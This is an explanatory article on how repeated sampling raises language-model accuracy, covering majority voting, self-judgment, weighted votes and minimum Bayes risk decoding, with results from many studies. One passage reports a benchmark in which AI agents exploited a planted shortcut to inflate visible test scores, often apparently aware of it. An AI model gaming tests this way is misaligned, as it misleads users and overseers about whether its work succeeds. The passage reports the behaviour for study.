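# Majority voting and self-judgment as sources of accuracy gains from repeated sampling

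## How one answer is picked from many samples

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question many times. Repeated sampling collects a batch of these answers and returns one of them. On mathematics, science and coding questions, the returned answer is usually right more often than a single answer would be, with no change to the model. The improvement can come from agreement, since an answer that many samples share tends to be more likely to be correct than one that appears once. It can also come from judgment, when a model reads the candidates and decides which is right. Some methods use only one of these and others combine them, so how much each contributed cannot be determined from the system's overall accuracy.

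### Sampling, accuracy and coverage

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it as

p(token) = exp(u / T) / Σ exp(u′ / T)

where u is the score of the token in question, the sum runs over the scores u′ of all tokens, and T is a positive number, the temperature. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes nearly all the probability. Every run then produces the same text and there is nothing to choose between. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that separate runs branch off at different tokens and may end in different answers. The price is that individual samples tend to get worse as the temperature rises. Experimenters commonly settle between 0.7 and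 1.

Single-sample accuracy is the share of questions that one randomly drawn output answers correctly. Coverage, which many papers call pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. If a single draw is right with probability p and the draws are independent, the chance that k draws include a right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate coverage from a log of N samples, c of them correct, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use

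pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

averaged over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the proportion of possible k-sample batches that contain no correct answer at all.

Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, on a set of competition-style problems named MATH. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Accuracy after picking one answer hardly changed over the same range, and the largest improvement from any of their selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. When a program can check each answer, as unit tests do for code, gains in coverage become gains in accuracy. Otherwise, coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy, because no rule that returns one of the samples can succeed on a question where every sample is wrong.

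High coverage is also weaker evidence of ability than it looks. A model that gives every possible text a nonzero probability reaches full coverage with unlimited samples. Coverage on MATH for Pythia-160M, a model several hundred times smaller than today's larger open models, rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000, and much of that gain presumably came from lucky guesses.

### Rules for picking

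The simplest rule is majority voting, also called self-consistency. A program extracts the final answer from each sample and returns the most frequent one. Despite the name, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, which may be far fewer than half. Xiao and Zhu give the usual rationale that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Voting requires final answers that a program can match, which rules out most essays and much code. For such texts, minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces exact matching with a similarity measure and returns the output that is on average most similar to the others.

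The remaining rules use verdicts, which are explicit judgments by a model that a candidate is correct or better than another candidate. A self-verdict comes from the model that wrote the samples, and an outside verdict comes from a different model or from a verifier trained on labels that someone else supplied.

One way to pick an answer is to put all the candidates into a single prompt and ask the model for the best. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, tests this with eight samples and calls it best-of-N, although most authors use that name only for scoring each candidate and returning the one with the highest score. The instruction strongly affects what the model does with the list. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) describes a method that instructs the model to pick the response most consistent with the rest, so the model takes a vote by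 choosing from a list.

Pointwise judging scores each candidate alone. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) have a model write a check of one solution, ending in yes or no, then repeat the check several times and average the results into a score between 0 and 1. A variant that uses less compute takes as the score the probability that the model's critique would begin with the word "Correct". Scores given in isolation have no fixed scale. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often give high marks to solutions that are plausible but wrong, and that the same models did better when they compared solutions side by side.

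Pairwise judging compares candidates side by side. It takes more judgments than scoring each candidate alone, since eight candidates form 28 pairs and sixteen form 120, so much of the design work goes into reducing the number of pairs compared. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use a knockout tournament, which needs only n − 1 matches for n candidates. Because models tend to favour a candidate for its position in the prompt, Guan and Du run each comparison in both orders and choose at random when the two results conflict. Their judges are different models from the ones that wrote the solutions, so their results don't concern self-judgment. Singh and colleagues have the model judge its own solutions. It rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, and each win is weighted by the margin divided by 9, subject to a small minimum, so a win by 9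 to 2 counts for 7/9 and a win by 6 to 5 counts for 1/9. The solution with the best weighted win rate becomes the answer. Pointwise and pairwise judging can also be combined. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, score every candidate alone and then make pairwise comparisons only among those within 0.05 of the top score.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, use a verdict-weighted vote, which groups the samples by final answer, as in an ordinary vote, but adds up the pointwise scores in each group instead of counting the samples. Suppose three samples answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two samples answer 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. An ordinary vote returns 12, while the weighted vote returns 15, by 1.7 to 0.7. If every score were the same, the two rules would always agree.

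### Why the source of the gain matters

A model that picks the right answer out of its own samples much more often than it gives the right answer when asked once seems to know more than its ordinary answers show. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) tests for this kind of mismatch by getting a response from a model and then asking the same model whether that response is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, write that even the most advanced models can produce an answer with high probability and then judge it wrong, or the reverse.

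How often a model produces an answer depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model will produce "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though a good judge would accept both. A model may therefore rate one of its own rare answers as correct when shown it.

It also matters whether a model that does something unintended can recognise what its developer intended. If it can, its own verdicts might be used to filter its outputs or train it further; otherwise the judgment has to come from elsewhere. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible test score but failed on hidden data. Its judge models classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent had inflated its score using such a shortcut. For six of the seven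 agents, between 88.4% and 100% of the runs that both judges classed this way contained signs that the agent was aware of the problem. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it hardly changed the rate of reward hacking (55.6% without the request, 56.3% with it).

This evidence suggests, but does not show, that the agents recognised the intended behaviour. Another language model inferred their awareness from transcripts, and one agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. An agent can also notice a shortcut without judging that the user would not want it. Selection experiments are a cleaner test because the model chooses from a fixed set of candidates, and researchers can check its choice against a known answer.

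A gain from voting cannot pass that test. In a majority vote, the model generates answers and a short program counts them, without assessing any candidate. The procedure would work just as well for a model that could not tell good answers from bad ones. A successful vote shows that the correct answer was already the most common one, which reflects how the model generates answers. Some researchers would dispute such a sharp distinction between agreement and judgment, but the two are at least separate operations, and an experimenter can run one without the other.

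When an outside judge picks the answer, the accuracy gain depends on the judge's ability, so it can't be credited to the solver alone. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a stronger checker improved on the majority vote, but the solver did worse than the vote on every benchmark when it checked its own answers.

### Dividing up the gain

These distinctions suggest a simple piece of accounting. Take one fixed set of samples and measure single-sample accuracy, the accuracy of majority voting, the accuracy of a selection rule that uses verdicts, and coverage. The vote gain is voting accuracy minus single-sample accuracy. The verdict gain is the accuracy of the verdict-based rule minus voting accuracy. Then

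total gain = vote gain + verdict gain

and the distance from the verdict-based rule up to coverage is accuracy that nobody has claimed: the right answer was in the batch and the rule returned something else. Either gain can be negative. Many authors report only the total, under the name generation-verification gap, which is the amount by which accuracy after a model selects among its own outputs exceeds its single-sample accuracy. They differ on whether voting counts as selection, so a large gap in one paper may consist mostly of vote gain and in another may exclude it.

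Two invented questions illustrate the arithmetic. On question 1, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of four wrong answers with probability 0.15. On question 2, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one wrong answer with probability 0.5. The remaining 0.2 is spread over so many other answers that none repeats.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
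| One random sample | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Vote over 3 samples | 46% | 29% | 37% |
| Vote over very many samples | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Coverage with 8 samples | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Coverage with very many samples | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ties broken at random, three samples are enough to show which way voting accuracy moves. As the number of samples grows, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this from the law of large numbers in *When More Sampling Hurts*. They conclude that on a question like question 2, where the most common answer is wrong but the correct one can still be sampled, voting accuracy falls to 0 as coverage rises to 1.

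Voting raises average accuracy from 35% towards 50% without judging any answer. This 15-point gain combines a large improvement on question 1 with a smaller loss on question 2. The other 50 points, up to full coverage, all lie on question 2, where counting more samples won't help. Only verdicts could recover them, by rejecting an answer that half the samples share. Real models can sometimes find a rare correct answer this way. Zhao and colleagues report a competition problem on which one sample in 200 was right and the model identified it using its own verdicts.

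Real logs show much the same pattern. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for each of 500 MATH problems. Single-sample accuracy was about 27%, voting levelled off at 45%, and coverage reached 88%. Voting therefore gained about 18 points but remained 43 points below coverage. The correct answer would have won an outright majority on only 20% of the problems. So in more than half of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer won with a minority of the votes, as in question 1, because the errors were scattered across different answers.

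### Overlap between votes and verdicts

A weakness of this accounting is that the split depends on which source is credited first, even though the model and samples are the same. If the verdicts in the two-question example were flawless, crediting the vote first would attribute 15 points to voting and 50 to the verdicts. Crediting the verdicts first would attribute all 65 points to them, since a flawless judge would also have found the answer to question 1 without any counting.

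When verdicts are imperfect, how much of the gain is credited to voting and how much to verdicts also depends on which is counted first. Tan and colleagues trained a model to judge its own solutions and tested it on 500 MATH problems with eight samples each. Accuracy was 52.3% for a single sample, 63.1% for the majority vote, 60.9% for the top-scored sample and 65.3% for a vote weighted by the verdicts. Of the total gain of 13.0 points, voting accounts for 10.8 and verdicts for 2.2 if voting is counted first, while verdicts account for 8.6 and voting for 4.4 if verdicts are counted first.

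The definition of verdict gain above credits the vote first, which is the more cautious convention. Counting votes takes little compute, and a judge that merely picks popular answers can look skilled if it is not compared with a plain count. Under this convention, however, a small verdict gain need not mean that the verdicts were poor, because they may have been right mainly on questions that the vote had already settled.

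A model's judgment can depend on the vote count when it sees all the candidates at once, because it can then see which answer is most common. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a model shown a set of candidate answers strongly tended to give the majority's answer. Prompting the model to self-reflect weakened that tendency considerably, but departing from the majority reduced accuracy when most of the candidates were right.

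## Self-consistency and the gain from counting answers

Majority voting over samples became a standard technique after a 2022 paper from Google, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues). The paper builds on chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt contains worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Researchers usually ran such prompts with greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of zero, which gives a single output. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 outputs, extracted whatever followed "The answer is" in each, and returned the most frequent answer. The method needs no training or labels. It is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, with a similarity of 1 between outputs whose answers match and 0 otherwise.

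### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested four models with between 20 billion and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of the largest model, Google's PaLM-540B, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 went from 60.1% to 78.0%, Google's LaMDA-137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the smallest model, UL2-20B, from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting did not help a model that never found the answer or was just guessing. UL2 stayed at 0% when the task was to give the last letters of four words, and at about 50% when it was to say whether a coin was still heads up.

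These figures are now dated. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) tested eleven newer open models but left out GSM8K because it had become too easy.

The 17.9-point gain for PaLM is also not quite a vote gain as defined earlier, because it is measured from greedy decoding rather than one random sample. The two baselines can differ by several points. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one random sample and 26.9% with a vote over 40 samples. The gain is 3.3 points over greedy decoding, the baseline Wang and colleagues used, and 7.2 points over one random sample.

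### Did the model's own probabilities help?

A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, so a vote could give more weight to the samples the model found more probable. Wang and colleagues tried this in two forms. The raw probability of a sample is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The length-normalised version is

exp( (1/K) Σ log P(token) )

where K is the number of tokens, which amounts to the typical probability of a single token. They also tried averaging the weights behind each answer instead of adding them up. The results for PaLM-540B on GSM8K were as follows.

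| How the answer was picked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one output | 56.5% |
| Plain count of 40 samples | 74.4% |
| Sum of length-normalised probabilities | 74.1% |
| Sum of raw probabilities | 59.9% |
| Average of length-normalised probabilities | 22.1% |

Weighting votes by raw probability works badly because it mostly gives more weight to short texts. If a typical token has probability 0.9, a sample 20 tokens shorter than another gets about eight times the weight. A few short samples then decide the vote, and accuracy falls back towards that of a single output.

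Length-normalised weights do no harm, but only because they hardly vary. Wang and colleagues found that the model assigned about the same probability to each of its samples for a question, so adding up the weights is almost the same as counting. Averaging the same weights removes the count, so an answer that turned up once can beat one that turned up thirty times if its single sample has a slightly higher weight. Accuracy then drops by 52 points, because practically all the useful information was in the count.

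In a footnote, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot distinguish well between correct solutions and wrong solutions". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that PaLM's probabilities do not distinguish them well. Those probabilities partly reflect wording, as in the noble gases example. Wang and colleagues did not prompt PaLM to judge its solutions, so it may have been able to judge them better than its probabilities suggest.

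### Why counting works

A large enough batch of samples reveals which answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability p and the most common wrong answer with probability q. Each new sample raises the correct answer's lead over that rival by one vote with probability p, lowers it by one with probability q, and otherwise leaves it alone. After k samples

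average lead = k(p − q)

standard deviation = √( k(p + q − (p − q)²) )

The average lead grows in proportion to k but its standard deviation only in proportion to √k, so a less probable answer can be ahead after a few samples but is increasingly unlikely to be as k grows. On question 1 of the earlier example, p is 0.4 and each of the four wrong answers has probability 0.15. After 8 samples, the correct answer leads a given wrong answer by 2 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so the wrong answer may well be ahead. After 100 samples, the average lead is 25 votes and the standard deviation is 7.

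The same arithmetic lowers the accuracy of voting when the model gives a wrong answer more often than the correct one, as on question 2. The table shows both questions as the number of samples grows.

| Samples | Correct answer leads (0.4 against 0.15) | Correct answer trails (0.3 against 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 8 | 64% | 26% | 45% |
| 40 | 96% | 7% | 52% |
| 100 | over 99% | 1% | 50% |
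| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Average accuracy peaks and then falls slightly, because accuracy on the first question rises faster than accuracy on the second falls. Bay and Yearick cite experiments by Chen and colleagues in which voting accuracy rose and then fell on benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems. In practice, a rise followed by a plateau seems to be more common. Komiyama and colleagues, who drew at least 80 answers per problem from each model, report that accuracy generally increased with the number of votes.

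The curve flattens because questions settle at very different speeds. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that k votes return the most probable answer:

1 − (m − 1) · exp(−kγ² / 2)

where m is the number of possible answers and γ is the margin in probability between the top two. The bound is loose. For the first question in the table it guarantees 99% only at 192 samples, while the true figure passes 99% before 100. Its useful part is the γ², which means that halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The first few samples settle the questions with wide margins, and each further batch settles fewer of those that remain. Komiyama and colleagues exploit this by stopping as soon as the leader looks safe. With one open model on 500 MATH problems, an average of three samples per problem matched the accuracy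 of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed hundred.

Once voting has settled on an answer even for questions where the top answers are nearly tied, accuracy stays at the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. In the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct log, Bay and Yearick found that voting had nearly reached this limit by 64 samples. On a typical problem, the model's 256 answers were about as varied as if it had chosen evenly among thirteen different answers.

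### Samples as jurors

The usual justification for majority decisions is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) states it for two options and independent voters who are each right with the same probability above one half. As voters are added, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101.

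The proof also shows why each added pair of voters matters less than the last. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) compares an odd number of voters with the same group plus two. The two new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both vote against it. Such narrow majorities become rarer as the group grows.

Repeated samples from a language model meet the theorem's independence condition almost perfectly, because each run makes its own random draws and has no access to the other runs. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 samples and found that the success rate on a given problem varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce (an estimated correlation of 0.0007). Critics of the theorem usually doubt that human voters are independent, since people read the same newspapers and talk to each other.

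The assumption about competence is the weak one. The correct answer can win with only a plurality, which is less than Condorcet required. But on some questions a wrong answer is the most likely one. The samples all come from one probability distribution and share its bias, so drawing more of them independently makes the wrong result more certain. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states that voting removes sampling variance but not systematic bias.

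How much a model's errors scatter depends partly on whether its reasoning mode is on. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. On 500 MATH problems, that chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. The difference remained among problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so it does not come from reasoning models failing on a different set of problems.

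As expected, voting on MATH added fewer raw points for reasoning models than for non-reasoning models, but reasoning models also had less room to improve. With eight samples, voting recovered about a quarter of the missing accuracy for both. Reasoning makes errors more uniform, but it also cut the share of problems on which most samples are wrong by a factor of 2.7, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

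### When voting lowers accuracy

Two papers from 2026 report that voting often does harm, but they define harm differently. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Bahuguna counts a question as harmed if a 64-sample vote has lower expected accuracy than one random sample. By this definition, voting harmed 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

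Average accuracy nevertheless rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The definition ignores the size of the loss, so a question on which accuracy falls from 5% to zero counts as much as any other. The largest possible loss is also smaller than the largest possible gain. A correct answer that is less likely than a wrong one has a probability below one half, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most about 50 points. When the correct answer narrowly leads three rivals, its probability may be only just above one quarter, and voting can then raise accuracy by nearly 75 points. Bahuguna observed losses of up to 47 points and gains of up to 70, which fit these limits well.

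The headline percentages therefore mostly reflect how weak these models are on GPQA Diamond. Llama's single-sample accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and at that level a model's most common answer will be wrong on most questions. Still, the average gain from voting was not robust. On the 151 questions Bahuguna set aside to test the hypotheses, Qwen scored 31.8% both with one sample and with 64 votes.

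Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help. Bahuguna estimates that a perfect rule for choosing the number of samples on each question would put Qwen 10 to 12 points above its single-sample accuracy, compared with 2.7 points from voting on every question. The level of agreement, the obvious signal to use, failed here, although Wang and colleagues had found that it tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and for Llama the figure was 28.6%. Stopping early on questions with high agreement saved samples but did not improve accuracy.

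In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) count a problem as harmed by voting if the greedy answer was right and the majority vote was wrong, and as rescued if the reverse was true. They tested two models of at most a billion parameters, each at full precision and compressed to 4 bits, on 200 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, with five samples per vote. Across the eight settings, voting harmed between 3% and 10.5% of problems and rescued between 4% and 12.5%. It raised accuracy over the greedy answer in seven settings, by 1.5 to 7 points.

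In the remaining setting, the compressed Qwen model on MATH, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 9.5%. This drop comes from a single run in which 14 problems were lost and 8 gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time.

This kind of harm also has a different cause from the harm in Bahuguna's data. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so the count had probably not yet settled on the model's most probable answer. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious remedy, since the correct answer was often already in the batch. But they did not test larger batches, and some of these results could well reverse with 40 votes. There is less reason to expect a reversal on GPQA Diamond, where 64 samples had already made the leading answer fairly clear.

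### Weighting votes by token probabilities

Later methods return to the idea that failed for PaLM, with better measures of confidence. They fall between counting and judging, because they use information in the probabilities that a count ignores but don't ask the model whether a solution is correct. Any improvement over plain voting is therefore neither a vote gain nor a verdict gain.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, look at the probabilities of all tokens the model could have written at each step, and not only the one it chose:

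self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σ Σ log(V · p)

Here n is the length of the sample, V is the size of the vocabulary, p is the probability of one token at one position, and the sums run over all positions and all tokens. The score is zero if every token is equally likely and grows as the probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

Some samples get inflated scores, so Kang and colleagues use only the ranking. With N samples, the one ranked r receives (N − r + 1)^c votes. Setting c to zero gives a plain count, while a very large c effectively selects the top-ranked sample's answer. In one of their examples, six samples answer a word problem whose solution is 64. The top-ranked sample gives 12.5, the next two give 64, and the last three give 50. A plain count selects 50, and taking the highest-scoring sample selects 12.5. With c = 1, the samples get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, so 64 wins with 9 votes,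 against 6 each for 12.5 and 50.

The effect on a whole benchmark is much smaller than the example suggests. Kang and colleagues drew 64 samples per MATH problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first usable answer was right 49.1% of the time, plain voting reached 63.4%, and the best weighted vote reached 64.1%. Counting added 14.3 points and the weights another 0.7. Picking the answer with the highest self-certainty score, without a vote, reached 56.7%. The 0.7 somewhat overstates the gain from weighting because it comes from the best of several values of c on the test problems themselves. With c = 2, the weighted vote fell to 60.0%. Averaging the scores behind each answer again did very poorly, with 32.9% accuracy.

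*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced *DeepConf*, which scores each sample by its least confident stretch of text, discards the lowest-scoring samples and weights the votes of the rest. The paper tests the method on 20 combinations of model and mathematics competition, with up to 512 samples per problem. Keeping the top 90% of samples improved accuracy over plain voting by 0.17 points on average. Keeping only the top 10% improved it by 1.22 points on average, but the results ranged from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 4.7, and accuracy fell in eight of the 20. The losses came from problems on which the model was most confident in a wrong answer.

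The least favourable evidence for weighted voting comes from Althoubi, who compared seven weighting methods with plain voting across eight models and five benchmarks. The weights came from token probabilities and other signals such as response length. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. With eight samples per problem, weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time. Althoubi did not test methods that discard samples, so the result does not rule out the larger gains reported for *DeepConf*, which also used far more samples.

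Bahuguna offers a partial explanation for why weighting the votes makes so little difference. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its chosen option letter on GPQA Diamond, the probability was nearly always close to 1, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. In those dissenting samples, the median odds in favor of the chosen letter over the next-best one were at least 780 million to one. Across the whole benchmark, correct samples were slightly more likely than wrong ones to have a very large margin between the two letters (82% against 76%), but Bahuguna detected no such difference among samples for the same question. The probabilities gave some indication of which questions the model would get right, but a weighted vote has to choose between answers to the same question.

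Some methods described as confidence weighting use more than token probabilities. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) lists four possible weights for a method called confidence-informed self-consistency. One is the length-normalised probability that Wang and colleagues tried. The other three are self-verdicts, because the model rates its own answer in response to a follow-up prompt, although the votes are added up in the same way.

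## Minimum Bayes risk decoding and agreement between differing texts

Majority voting fails when every sample is worded differently, as often happens in translation. Eikema and Aziz (*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, 2020) drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence from a Sinhala-to-English model. For 87% of the sentences, all 1,000 were different, so each translation would have received one vote. Translations with different wording can still share most of their meaning, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses this partial agreement to choose one.

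### How the method works

The procedure starts with N samples from the model. A program compares each sample with every sample in the batch, using a similarity measure u, and averages the results:

score(y) = (1/N) Σ u(y, y′)

Here y is the candidate, and the sum runs over the N samples y′. MBR outputs the candidate with the highest score. In decision theory, the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss when the truth is uncertain. MBR measures loss as dissimilarity to a good text, and since no good text is provided, it uses the samples instead.

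*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that the exact risk is a sum over every text the model could produce, with each text weighted by its probability. No computer can carry out that sum, so MBR decoding approximates it with a batch of samples. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the result approaches the ideal choice at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore roughly halves the remaining shortfall.

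Suppose a model translates the German sentence "Die Bank ist heute geschlossen" three times. "Bank" can mean a bank or a bench, and the third translation wrongly uses "bench". Each translation has five words, so the share of words two translations have in common can serve as their similarity.

| Candidate | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
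| The bank is closed today | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| The bank is shut today | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| The bench is shut today | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

"The bank is shut today" is selected because it lies between the other two. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) similarly describes MBR as picking the most central point of the batch. The example also shows a weakness of word overlap. Replacing "closed" with "shut" lowers the overlap as much as replacing "bank" with "bench", so a correct translation and a wrong one both score 0.80.

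Bertsch and colleagues show that majority voting is MBR decoding with a cruder measure, which is 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. If five of eight samples answer 12, each of the five has an average score of 5/8, and no sample with another answer can score more than 3/8. The most frequent answer always has the highest average. If the measure requires the whole text to match, not just the final answer, MBR returns the most frequent text instead. With enough samples, that is the model's most probable text.

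### Comparison with the most probable translation

For years, translation systems tried to output the most probable text. They usually approximated it with beam search, which extends a handful of partial translations word by word and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Eikema and Aziz argue that this is a poor target because the probability is spread over so many different translations. On news text, 1,000 samples from their German and English models covered on average only 7% to 9% of the total probability. They also cite earlier work that found the most probable translation is often empty. An empty text only has to be more probable than any single good translation, and thousands of good translations may share the rest of the probability. MBR would hardly ever choose the empty text because it resembles none of the other samples.

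They tested MBR with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, a score based on matching words, as the similarity measure. The results below are METEOR scores against human translations, averaged over both directions of each language pair. The last row shows what a selector with access to the human translation could achieve, which is the equivalent of coverage for questions with one right answer.

| How the translation was picked | German and English | Nepali or Sinhala and English |
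|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| MBR over 30 samples | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Best of the 30 samples | 38.3 | 28.9 |

MBR improved on a single sample by 10.8 points for German and 4.2 for the other languages, which is the closest equivalent here to a gain from voting. It beat beam search only for Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data and were less certain. This comparison somewhat favours MBR, because MBR selected translations using METEOR, the same metric used to grade them.

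### Comparison with a quality score

Reranking is a form of best-of-N that scores each candidate on its own, whereas MBR compares candidates with one another. A separate model reads the source sentence and one candidate translation and predicts the translation's quality without seeing a human translation. The candidate with the highest predicted quality is chosen. Reranking needs N evaluations, while MBR needs about N², so 1,024 candidates take 1,024 evaluations with reranking and roughly a million with MBR.

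*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) compares MBR decoding with reranking on four sets of translations, two from large models and two from small ones. MBR decoding used COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, to measure similarity. One reranker used COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. A second reranker combined four learned quality scores with the translation model's own probability, using weights tuned on separate data. Human raters then scored the results from 1 to 5.

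| How the translation was picked | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking by COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |

All the translations are from English. Reranking by COMET-QE raised the automatic COMET score but lowered the human rating in all four columns, most likely because searching through many candidates for a high score also finds the ones whose quality the scorer overestimates. MBR beat this reranker every time, but the tuned reranker did about as well as MBR or better. Experts who marked individual errors in the large models' translations also rated tuned reranking highest of these four methods. They rated MBR below beam search for German.

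The human ratings show that a single learned verdict is easy to exploit and that combining several is safer. They don't show that agreement is better than verdicts in general. The comparison also doesn't isolate the difference between the two methods, because COMET and COMET-QE are different networks and MBR chose among fewer candidates.

### Grading with the measure that made the choice

MBR can be exploited in a similar way. Bertsch and colleagues note that it tends to improve scores most on the measure used for selection, and that it inherits that measure's faults. COMET, for example, is not very sensitive to names and numbers, and earlier researchers found that MBR with COMET made more errors in both.

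Evaluating with a different automatic measure does not solve the problem. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and ran MBR with a dozen measures. When they used MetricX, a learned measure on which lower is better, the MetricX score fell from 1.58 for greedy decoding to 0.66. Scores on most other learned measures improved too, but chrF, which compares strings of characters, worsened from 57.2 to 50.3. Learned measures seem to make some of the same errors, so a translation that one wrongly prefers can also score well on another.

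Human annotators marked errors in these systems' translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Their annotations showed no improvement over greedy decoding when MBR or reranking used a single measure. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the method favoured fluent but inaccurate translations. Ranking the candidates by several measures and choosing the one with the best average rank did produce significantly better translations than greedy decoding. Some earlier human evaluations had favoured MBR with a single measure, so the result may depend on the model and the languages.

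More recent experiments show the same difficulty. In *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct marks the faulty passages in translations, and MBR chooses among 256 versions of its markings. The chosen versions scored higher than the most probable ones on SoftF1, the measure used for selection (0.932 against 0.919), but lower on plain F1, a stricter measure of overlap with human markings (0.513 against 0.531). They also scored slightly higher on two other measures of agreement with human evaluators, so whether MBR appears to help depends on the measure.

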